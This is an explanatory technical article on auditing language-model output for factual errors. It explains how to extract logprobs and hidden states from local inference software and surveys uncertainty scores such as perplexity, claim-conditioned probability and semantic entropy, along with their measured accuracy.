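# Auditing generated text with the hidden states and token probabilities of locally run language models

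## What a locally run language model lets you record

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, computing at each step how probable every possible next piece is. Many people use a model hosted by a company, through a website or programming interface, and the company decides what they receive besides the generated text. Other people download a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and run the model locally, on their own hardware, where they can record every number it computes.

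Language models write false statements in the same assured prose as true ones, so readers often have little evidence in the text alone to tell them apart. Researchers have therefore built detectors that use a model's internal numbers to look for factual errors, unsafe content and statements that the model represents as false. What a detector can use depends on the auditor's access to the model. Black-box access provides only the text, grey-box access adds some internal outputs such as token probabilities, and white-box access covers the weights and all internal values. White-box access requires published weights, or weights the auditor trained. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes the company's own inspection tool, which works on models from DeepSeek, Mistral or IBM but not on the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

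### From a sentence to a probability

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes, and gives each one an ID number from the model's vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is usually split into several. A token can be smaller than a letter. In an example from the documentation of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, a very small model's tokenizer splits "á" into two tokens, one for each byte that encodes it. Because a word can span several tokens, its probability is often the product of several token probabilities.

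The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. One run of a text through the whole stack is called a forward pass. Each layer mixes information from the preceding tokens into a token's vector and transforms the result. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, which researchers also call an activation. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that a hidden state is valid only in the context of the text before it. For example, the token "is" has different hidden states after "The capital of Australia" and after "My name". Later tokens don't affect a token's hidden states.

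At the top of the stack the model rescales the last token's final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix that has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, one raw score per possible next token. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, write it as

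$$p_t = \frac{\exp(z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{v}\exp(z_v/\tau)}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. Pretend that the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits 4, 2 and 1, and set the temperature to 1. The exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 64.71. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

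Software usually reports a token's log-probability, or logprob, which is the natural logarithm of its probability. Here the three logprobs are about −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and a more negative logprob means a less likely token. The gaps between logprobs equal the gaps between logits, because taking the logarithm of the softmax output amounts to subtracting the same constant from every logit.

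Entropy sums up the whole distribution in one number:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy for the three cities is about 0.52 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the model assigned all its probability to one city, and 1.10 nats, the maximum for three options, if the model assigned a third to each.

The model then draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats this until it draws a marker that ends the reply. The person running the model can change the probabilities used in the draw. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.84 to 0.63. The top-k setting discards all but the k likeliest tokens before the draw, and top-p keeps the smallest group of the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Two logs may therefore show 0.84 and 0.63 for the same model in the same state, because one program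 recorded the probability before applying the temperature and the other recorded it after.

### Recording during writing, and scoring afterwards

An auditor can collect these numbers on two occasions. One is while the model generates text, when each new token brings its own logits and hidden states. The auditor can then act on them before the reply is complete, or even before it begins. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, that reads the prompt's last token and estimates the probability of a hallucination before the model generates any text.

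An auditor can also record hidden states and token probabilities after the text has been written. To score a finished text, the auditor feeds it to a model and runs a forward pass without generating anything. At each position the model computes a distribution over the next token, as it does when writing, and the auditor looks up the probability of the token that comes next in the text. The model can process all the tokens together because they are available from the start, whereas writing needs a separate step for each new token.

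The scores of single tokens combine into a score for the whole. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, give the standard form for a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

$$\log p(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A reply of three tokens with logprobs −0.17, −2.17 and −0.05 has a total logprob of −2.39, or a probability of about 0.09. Each added token can only lower the total, so long texts look improbable just because of their length. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of that effect. The average here is −0.80, and the exponential of 0.80 gives a perplexity of 2.2, which is equivalent, on average, to choosing each token from 2.2 equally likely options.

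A forward pass works the same way wherever the tokens came from, so a local model can score its own reply from last week, a newspaper article, or an answer from a hosted model whose provider returned no internal values. When the model reading the text is different from the model under audit (the generator), the reader is called an observer model. Its logprobs measure how predictable the text is to the observer, and its hidden states are the observer's representation of the text. They don't reveal the generator's internal state when it wrote the text.

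When a model scores its own earlier reply, the token probabilities and hidden states should match those from when it wrote the reply, provided that the tokens and everything before them are identical. The preceding text includes the system instructions and the formatting marks that chat software adds around each message. If the auditor has only the reply, the model processes it in a different context, so the probabilities and hidden states differ. Even with the full context, the match is not always exact. The llama.cpp documentation warns that, on some hardware backends, logits can differ slightly between processing a prompt and generating tokens.

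### What the software returns

In principle, the owner of a local model can record the full set of logits at every position, the logprobs of the prompt and reply, and the hidden states at every layer. The owner can also record attention weights, which determine how much each token's computation draws on each earlier token. Each layer has several sets of these weights, one per attention head. Gradients measure how much an output, such as one token's logprob, would change if some internal value changed slightly. Recording them requires a second pass that runs backwards through the network. How easy it is to record any of this depends on the program that runs the model.

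Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, lets you record the most. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* lists the token sequences, the prediction scores at each step, the hidden states and the attentions among the possible outputs of the library's `generate()` function. According to the documentation for version 4.33, the hidden states have one entry per generated token, and each entry contains one tensor (a block of numbers) per layer. You can score a finished text by calling the model on it directly, without `generate()`. You can also compute gradients, because the library runs models as ordinary PyTorch code. Scripts written for older versions may need repair, since Transformers 5.0 renamed the classes that hold the generation outputs. LM-Polygraph, a library of uncertainty measures, includes a workaround for this change.

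That openness comes with slower generation, so organisations that serve a model to many users tend to run it on an inference engine, a program built for throughput. vLLM, a major open-source engine, can return logprobs without additions. Its `logprobs` setting returns the logprob of each generated token along with those of the likeliest candidates, and its `prompt_logprobs` setting covers the tokens of the input. The second setting makes scoring possible. The auditor submits the finished text as a prompt, requests one generated token, the minimum vLLM accepts, and discards it. A value of −1 for either setting requests the entire vocabulary, but the default cap is 20 logprobs per token, according to an automated answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*. Whoever runs the engine can raise the cap, though requesting very many logprobs slows generation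 considerably. According to another automated answer, in *How to get probs directly*, vLLM calculates logprobs before applying temperature, top-k and top-p, so they describe the model's own distribution and not the altered one from which it drew. Other engines offer similar settings. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, for example, documents an option that returns the raw logits of every prompt token and recommends it for scoring.

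vLLM added support for saving hidden states later, in version 0.18, for a reason unrelated to auditing. Engineers speed up large models by letting a small "draft" model guess several tokens ahead, and some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input. According to Schmitt-Ulms, the developers reused this channel by sending the hidden states to a dummy draft model, which only stores them until another component writes them to disk. The first release saved hidden states only for the prompt, but vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* now documents an option to include the generated tokens. The user names the layers in advance, and each request produces a file with the token numbers and a block of hidden states arranged by token, layer and vector position. For a text of about 8,000 tokens, the file takes up 268 MB at four layers of Qwen3-8B.

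According to the documentation, the feature does not work with chunked prefill, which processes a long prompt in pieces, so the operator has to turn chunked prefill off. The feature also returns the last layer's hidden states without the final rescaling step, so anyone who multiplies them by the output matrix to recover the logits must rescale them first.

For vLLM-Hook, IBM's plugin for vLLM, Ko and colleagues distinguish passive use, which records internal values and leaves the reply unchanged, from active use, which alters the values to steer the reply. Auditing needs only passive use. A configuration file names the layers, heads and token positions to capture. The plugin also gives access to attention weights. According to DMI's *Beyond Hidden States*, fast engines compute attention in one fused operation and never store the weights in a form that can be copied. vLLM-Hook therefore saves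 the queries and keys, the vectors from which the weights derive, and recomputes the weights of selected heads afterwards.

Ko and colleagues justify the plugin partly by stating that vLLM gives no access to important internal states. That is out of date for hidden states, because vLLM now has its own feature for extracting them, although this feature provides neither attention nor steering. The choice between the two is now mostly practical. IBM's *vLLM.hook* reports its own benchmark, in which the plugin's hidden states were numerically equivalent to vLLM's when both captured all tokens, and the plugin was much faster when the auditor wanted only the last token. I expect most such differences to shrink as both projects develop.

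llama.cpp, which many people use to run compressed models on a laptop or a single graphics card, is less accommodating. Its server has an `n_probs` setting that returns the likeliest candidates for each generated token, and a further option, `post_sampling_probs`, that reports probabilities after top-k and the other sampling steps. Neither covers the prompt. The author of localbench, in *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, had to patch the program to get logprobs for prompt text. Scoring is still possible without a patch, because llama.cpp comes with a separate perplexity tool that runs a finished text through a model and can save all the logits. Its documentation cautions against comparing the resulting perplexities with those from other projects, since the exact values depend heavily on implementation details.

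The llama.cpp server's `/embeddings` endpoint returns one hidden-state vector per input token if the user turns off pooling, which normally averages them together. These vectors come from the end of the network. To see the layers in between, a user has to work with llama.cpp's developer examples. One prints every operation and its data during a run. Another, a debugging tool, logs the same kind of data and can save logits or embeddings alongside the token IDs. Transformers or vLLM will be easier for an auditor who plans to train probes on many layers.

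Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between the hidden states produced by Transformers and vLLM can cause bugs when engineers train draft models on one and deploy them on the other. Probes also take hidden states as input, so it is sensible to test a probe on the engine that will run it.

### Measuring a detector

A detector turns the recorded signals into a score for each text, with higher scores meaning more suspicion. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random bad text gets a higher score than a random good one. Suppose a detector gives three false answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four correct answers the scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The false answer has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of a false and a correct answer. The two exceptions pair the false answer at 0.3 with the correct answers at 0.5 and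 0.4. The AUROC is therefore 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Published AUROC values vary between models even for one simple method. Nguyen and colleagues scored answers to trivia questions by the negative logprob of the model's most likely answer, and the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across five open models. These values also depend on how researchers define a correct answer. Here, an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded a fixed threshold, which only roughly approximates human judgment.

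To use a detector, one picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.45, the detector in the example flags two of the three false answers and one of the four correct ones. Its false positive rate, the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flags, is 25%. This differs from the share of flagged texts that are acceptable, which here is one in three. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all three false answers but raises the false positive rate to 50%. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds because it depends only on how the detector ranks the texts.

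A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often the claims are true. If it assigns an 80% chance of being true to each of 100 claims, and 80 of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are true, it is overconfident. A detector can rank claims well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every score from a well-calibrated detector makes the probabilities wrong but doesn't change the AUROC.

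### A likely word and a true claim

A token's probability, such as the 0.84 for "Canberra", is the model's estimate of how likely that token is to come next in the text, not how likely the sentence's claim is to be true.

A token can have a high probability even when it completes a false statement. After "Lightning never strikes the same place", a model will give "twice" a very high probability because the saying is familiar, though it is false. A correct token can also have a low probability because the sentence could continue in many ways. After "The capital of Australia is", a real model might go on with "Canberra", "a", "located" or "the", among many others, and each could lead to a true sentence. Spreading probability over these options lowers each one's score and raises the entropy, even if the model gives almost no probability to any other city. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated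 about words, so that tokens given 80% come next 80% of the time, could repeat every popular error in the texts it learned from.

Measuring uncertainty about answers, rather than words, has a related limit. Bono and colleagues had models match table entries to items in Wikidata, a public database, and ran each prompt ten times. They measured how much the chosen answers varied and treated high variation as a reason for human review. For some entries, the models gave the same wrong answer in all ten runs, so any threshold low enough to flag those answers would flag every answer.

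## Token probabilities as signs of error

Token probabilities are related to truth closely enough to help find errors, though they don't measure it directly. When a model lacks a fact, it usually spreads its probability over several candidates, so the name or date it writes tends to have a low probability. Detectors based on this need no labelled examples and little extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities as it writes. These detectors are not very accurate on their own, and most research on them has tried to explain why.

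### From many probabilities to one score

Suppose a model writes a four-token claim that ends in a one-token date, and the token probabilities are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.31. The sequence log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, is −1.35. The length-normalised mean is −0.34, and the perplexity is about 1.40. Four tokens at 0.71 each would have the same perplexity, so an auditor can't tell from the average that the date is doubtful, but can find it by looking for the lowest token probability, 0.31.

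The longer the text, the less a single doubtful token changes the average. If the same date appears in a 40-token sentence whose other tokens all have a probability of 0.95, the perplexity is 1.08, compared with 1.05 without the date. In the sum of the logprobs, the 39 ordinary tokens outweigh the doubtful one, contributing −2.00 against the date's −1.17. Averages can also differ little between easy and hard tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mean logprob of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was about −0.20 on routine laboratory workflows and −0.27 on much harder scientific problems, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.82 and 0.76.

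Papers don't agree on what to call these scores. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses "perplexity" for the mean negative logprob, 0.34 in the example, while Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, take the exponential and would report 1.40. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two as one quantity on different scales. The choice doesn't affect the AUROC, but a threshold set on one scale is useless on the other. (Perplexity also has a separate use as a filter for abnormal prompts.)

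The entropy at a position doesn't depend on which token the model draws there. If a model gives one date a probability of 0.90 but draws another with a probability of 0.05, the entropy is low even though the chosen token was improbable, so entropy and token probability catch different mistakes. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) lists nine scores that an auditor can compute from the logprobs of a single pass, including the average, maximum and sum of the token entropies. The maximum makes more sense than the average for finding one wrong fact, and Fadeeva and colleagues found that it worked noticeably better in preliminary experiments.

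The margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. If the date has probability 0.31 and the next most likely token has 0.29, the margin is 0.02 and the model was close to writing a different year. If no other token exceeds 0.02, the margin is at least 0.29. An auditor needs only two logprobs to compute the margin, whereas exact entropy requires logprobs for the full vocabulary. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) had only the top 20 logprobs for each token, so they assigned the remaining probability to a single "other" token. They note that this probably underestimates the entropy slightly.

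### Harmless doubt and confident error

All these scores depend on the assumption that low probability indicates error. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how this can fail in both directions within one reply. A Llama model had to track the positions of football players through a series of swaps. It began its last sentence with "At the end of the match", and the token "At" had a probability of only 0.252. The alternatives "After", at 0.222, and "Now", at 0.173, would have led to the same statement in different words. Earlier in the reply, the model had written that Claire was now "left" midfielder instead of "right", and the wrong word had a probability of 0.773. A detector that flags tokens in order from least to most probable would flag the harmless "At" well before the incorrect "left".

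Probability divides among acceptable tokens when an answer can be paraphrased, and also when a question has several correct answers. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-2 to name a president. The most likely first name, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377, because many other names would also have been right. When they asked about the future of the universe, an unsolved question, the most likely token had a very high probability. They attribute this to the model having learned only one hypothesis.

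Models also give rare terms low probabilities, whether or not they use them correctly, but these probabilities rise when the terms are repeated. *ChemAU* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to calculate how many moles there are in 80 grams of "Yellow Prussiate of Potash". The model misidentified the substance as potassium ferricyanide, which has a different formula. The wrong name scored 0.72 the first time it appeared, 0.81 the second and 1.0 the third. (The paper calls these values logits, though they look like probabilities.) The model had no new evidence for the name, but was more likely to write it because it was already in the model's own text. A detector that judges each step separately would therefore be less likely to flag the error with each repetition.

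Liu and colleagues compensate by adding a term for position. The uncertainty of step $i$ in a chain of $L$ steps is

$$U_i = \max_j\left(-\log p_{ij}\right) + \alpha\,(L-i)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of the step's $j$-th token and $\alpha$ is a constant. Early steps receive a larger addition, so the detector is strictest where an error would do the most damage. The system checks the steps in order, corrects the first one above the threshold, and has the model write the rest again.

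A false document in the prompt can make a falsehood highly probable, just as popular errors in the training data can. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors. Each of the three models tested had low uncertainty on the questions it had mostly answered correctly without any passage but mostly answered wrongly with the false one. When an answer is drawn from a retrieved document, its token probabilities can therefore look reassuring even though the document is wrong.

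Token probabilities also do not match the odds of events. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin, and both answered "heads" in all ten runs, with a probability of almost 1. When asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 gave a four a probability of 0.96, and still 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die. Training can reduce this fault. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning twelve models on synthetic distributions made them better random samplers, and that the improvement carried over to ordinary language.

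### Counting only the words that matter

One repair is to give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning. The method known as tokenSAR replaces the plain mean with

$$U = -\sum_{t} w_t \log p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{R_t}{\sum_{s} R_s}$$

where $R_t$ is the relevance of token $t$. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) leaves the relevance function open. A common choice is to delete the token and let a second model measure how much the sentence's meaning changes. If the date in the four-token example gets a weight of 0.7 and each other token 0.1, the weighted mean is 0.84 instead of 0.34, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.31 instead of 1.40. The method is only as good as the model that judges relevance. Liu and colleagues warn that a general similarity model may treat two chemical statements as equivalent even when their key components differ.

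Weighting does nothing about synonyms. Fadeeva and colleagues deal with them by separating three kinds of uncertainty. A model may be undecided about which claim to make next, such as whether to give a person's birthplace or profession. It may be undecided between wordings of the same claim. Or it may be undecided about the content of the claim, such as which profession to name. Only uncertainty about content bears on truth, and their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to measure it alone:

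$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{same meaning}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k \in \text{same meaning or contradicting}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

Suppose a model writes "Her father was a doctor", and the probabilities for the last word were 0.35 for "doctor", 0.15 for "physician", 0.10 for "lawyer" and 0.20 for "native". CCP adds the probabilities of "doctor" and "physician", which mean the same thing here, and divides the sum by the total for "doctor", "physician" and "lawyer". It leaves out "native" because that word would have begun a claim about where he came from. The result is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83, although "doctor" alone had a probability of only 0.35. CCP stays low for a doubtful date when the alternatives are other dates, since each would change the claim. If "1987" has a probability of 0.31, "1986" 0.28 and "1988" 0.22, CCP is 0.31/0.81, or 0.38.

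The method sorts the alternatives by substituting each of the ten most likely words into the text and passing the old and new versions to a natural language inference model, a small classifier that labels one text as entailing, contradicting or neutral towards another. Function words such as "of" automatically get a CCP of 1. The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of the CCPs of its words.

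Fadeeva and colleagues tested this on biographies of 100 famous people. GPT-4 split each biography into short claims, and FactScore, an automatic fact-checker, compared them with Wikipedia. Between 6% and 29% of the claims were wrong, depending on the model. The AUROC values for English were as follows:

| Score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability of the claim | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
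| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

CCP was the best detector for every model, but at 0.66 it is still weak. Some of the noise came from the labels, since FactScore agreed with human checkers on only 77% of claims. On 100 Vicuna claims that people checked by hand, CCP reached 0.78, the total probability 0.67, and FactScore, which can consult Wikipedia, 0.72. CCP's result is encouraging because it uses no outside source of facts, but 100 claims are too few to settle the comparison.

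The poor figures for GPT-3.5-turbo may be partly due to OpenAI's interface, which returned only five alternatives per token. In a separate test on an open model, going from ten alternatives to five lowered AUROC by 0.02. Running the inference model lengthened the whole job by 3% to 8%, not counting the time spent splitting the text into claims.

### The scale that softmax discards

Ma and colleagues argue that converting logits to probabilities discards their scale, which holds information about how much the model has learned. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the pairs [20, 18] and [30, 28] both become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. In their view, large logits for several tokens would mean that the model has learned several good answers, while small logits for all of them would mean that it has learned none.

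Their method, LogTokU, treats the $K$ largest logits $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ as amounts of evidence, with $\alpha_0$ as their sum, and computes two quantities:

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_k(\alpha_k+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{AU} = -\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_k+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\big)$$

Epistemic uncertainty (EU) falls as total evidence grows, from 0.050 for [20, 18] to 0.033 for [30, 28]. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) measures how evenly the evidence is divided among the candidates. Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A token's reliability is 1/(AU × EU), so a token is unreliable only when the evidence is both scarce and divided. A reply's score is the average reliability of its least reliable tokens.

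On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, LogTokU had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.80 across six Llama models, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for entropy and 0.61 to 0.68 for plain probability. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, had AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.63, although it is among the stronger methods in other tests. The TruthfulQA evaluation used an automatic similarity score to label answers as correct or incorrect.

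The theory behind LogTokU is less convincing than its scores. The gradients of the training loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so the loss never directly pushes all the logits up or down together. This casts doubt on Ma and colleagues' claim that ordinary training penalises shifts in the scale of the logits. The scale may still carry information as a by-product of how the network computes its logits, but only experiments can show whether it does. When Zhou and colleagues used the same formulas in their tests with false passages, EU stayed low while the models gave wrong answers. They got better results from classifiers trained on hidden states. LogTokU also needs raw logits, which an auditor cannot reconstruct from logprobs.

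### Finding the doubtful step in a chain of reasoning

An auditor checking a long piece of reasoning wants to find where it first went wrong. Wen and colleagues look for tokens whose probability is unstable. They add a little random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, and run the finished text through the model again. After 20 passes, they compute the variance of each token's logprob. In the football example, noise barely changed the probability of the harmless token "At", from 0.252 to 0.248. The probability of the wrong token, "left", fell from 0.773 to 0.696, while that of the correct token, "right", rose from 0.222 to 0.295.

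A faster, adversarial version uses gradients to find the small change in the embeddings that most reduces the probability of the whole reply, then checks which tokens lose the most probability. This requires one backward pass, one forward pass and about 3 GB of memory, and it took 0.28 seconds for a reply that took 12.79 seconds to generate.

To compare the scores, Wen and colleagues collected replies that contained errors and had GPT-5.6 mark the first wrong step in each. Human checkers agreed with 94% of the marks they inspected. The table shows, for each score, the share of replies whose first wrong step was among the 10% of steps ranked most uncertain. Flagging steps at random would give about 0.10.

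| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, logic | gpt-oss-20b, science | Qwen3.5, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean negative logprob | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| tokenSAR | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Random perturbation | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
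| Adversarial perturbation | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The lowest probability beats the mean in every column, as the four-token example suggests. Adversarial perturbation does best throughout, though it misses the first error in more than half of the replies. The science columns cover only 100 replies per model, so a gap such as that between 0.36 and 0.30 could be due to chance.

Perturbation detects plain factual errors poorly. When Wen and colleagues tested biographies, a method that compares several sampled replies reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.89 across three models, while every other score, including both forms of perturbation, fell between 0.57 and 0.72. A model can reproduce an invented birthplace stably under perturbation because the error does not depend on a delicate inference from the preceding text. An auditor therefore needs to decide which kind of error to look for before choosing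 a score.

### Asking the model about its own answer

An auditor can also ask the model directly whether an answer is true or false, using a prompt that contains the original question and the proposed answer. One forward pass gives the probability that the next token is "True", which researchers call P(True). Unlike the probability of the answer's own words, P(True) does not fall just because the answer could be phrased in many ways.

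Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They reported that it was encouragingly accurate and well calibrated across many tasks. They also found that it improved with model size, and improved further when they showed the model several of its own answers before asking it to judge one. The format varies between studies. For example, *SeSE* (2025) uses a multiple-choice question and measures the probability of option (a).

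P(True) has done worse in later comparisons, at least with small models. In the biography test above, it was close to guessing for three of the four models. It did better on hand-labelled Chinese claims, where its AUROC of 0.63 nearly matched CCP's 0.64. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B on short answers, and on one dataset P(True) had a ranking score of 52.3, against 76.9 for semantic entropy. A model with one billion parameters may be too weak to judge its own answers, which would fit the early finding about size.

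*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user. Presenting the answer as someone else's when computing P(True) may therefore make the score a more reliable sign of error, which can be tested on labelled examples.

### What post-training does to the numbers

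In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and it minimises its loss by matching the frequencies in that text. Developers then post-train it, first on example replies and then by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of the model's own replies that receive a high reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as redistributing probability within the pre-trained distribution. The reward usually applies to a whole reply. If answer A is right 60% of the time and only correct answers are rewarded, always giving A maximises the expected reward. Training can therefore push the model's probability for A towards 1 while its accuracy stays at 60%.

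Kadavath and colleagues' early claim that large language models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions may not hold for modern chat models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews studies in which both stages of post-training significantly damaged calibration. One of these studies identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* adds that the damage occurs even when accuracy improves. It also attributes the problem to benchmarks that reward guessing by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

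*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before answering, and found that the token stating the decision had an extreme probability after nearly every chain of reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text that supported the opposite answer, the model switched to that answer and still gave it a probability very close to 1. The decision token copies the conclusion of the text before it, so its probability contains almost no information about whether that conclusion is right. An auditor of a reasoning model therefore has to score the reasoning itself or compare several runs.

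This overconfidence comes from particular training choices. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that reasoning models tend to be worse calibrated than base models, especially when the reward depends only on correctness. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict chance outcomes with three reinforcement learning algorithms. Models trained with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated, but those trained with GRPO were extremely overconfident. The researchers traced this to the step in GRPO that divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of replies. Removing that step restored calibration.

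Other groups have changed the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* rewards calibration as well as correctness, and *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own token-level confidence as the reward. Both report better calibration, and the second reports no loss of accuracy. These fixes are not yet universal, since *RL-ARC* (October 2026) still describes standard reasoning training as often giving high confidence to wrong answers, and proposes its own remedy.

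If post-training inflates all probabilities but preserves their order, the auditor can still use them to detect errors by raising the threshold. But when nearly every answer has a probability above 0.99, as with the decision tokens of reasoning models, their order is of little use for separating errors from correct answers.

### Showing token probabilities to readers

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether colouring doubtful words in a text helps readers check it. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

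The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four groups. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw a single uncertainty percentage for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram of the supporting and opposing arguments with a percentage for each. These percentages were the model's own written estimates. The fourth group saw a heat map based on token probabilities, with a darker red behind less probable words and a slider to hide the lighter highlights.

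The heat map made people agree with the AI more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% without any uncertainty display. Agreement rose by about the same amount for wrong answers (from 51.7% to 57.3%) and correct ones (from 82.7% to 88.6%). Accuracy was 64.8% with the heat map and 65.7% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two displays did not raise agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. The argument diagram also led people to click fewer links and search less.

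Participants were divided on the heat map, and some found that it guided their attention to words worth checking. The experiment can't separate the effect of marking single words from that of using raw probabilities, because only the heat map did either. Raw probabilities are also the scores most likely to flag a correct "At" and miss a wrong "left". Villavicencio and colleagues did not test a display that marks doubtful claims instead of improbable words, so we don't yet know whether a better score would help readers more.

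## Comparing several sampled answers

A low token probability can mean that a model is uncertain between two facts, or only between two wordings of the same fact. Claim-conditioned probability separates these cases word by word. They can also be separated by having the model answer the same question several times and checking whether the answers mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Given the same prompt, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, because the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed.

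### Semantic entropy step by step

The auditor first samples several answers. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten at temperature 1, plus one at temperature 0.1, which stays close to the model's most likely reply. They judged the correctness of the low-temperature answer and used the other ten only to measure variation.

The next step is to sort the ten answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. If the question asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so they go into separate groups. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and opens a new group if none matches. Any natural language inference model, or a general chat model with a suitable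 prompt, can do the comparing.

Finally, the auditor estimates each group's probability $P(c)$ and takes the entropy over groups instead of over tokens:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c)$$

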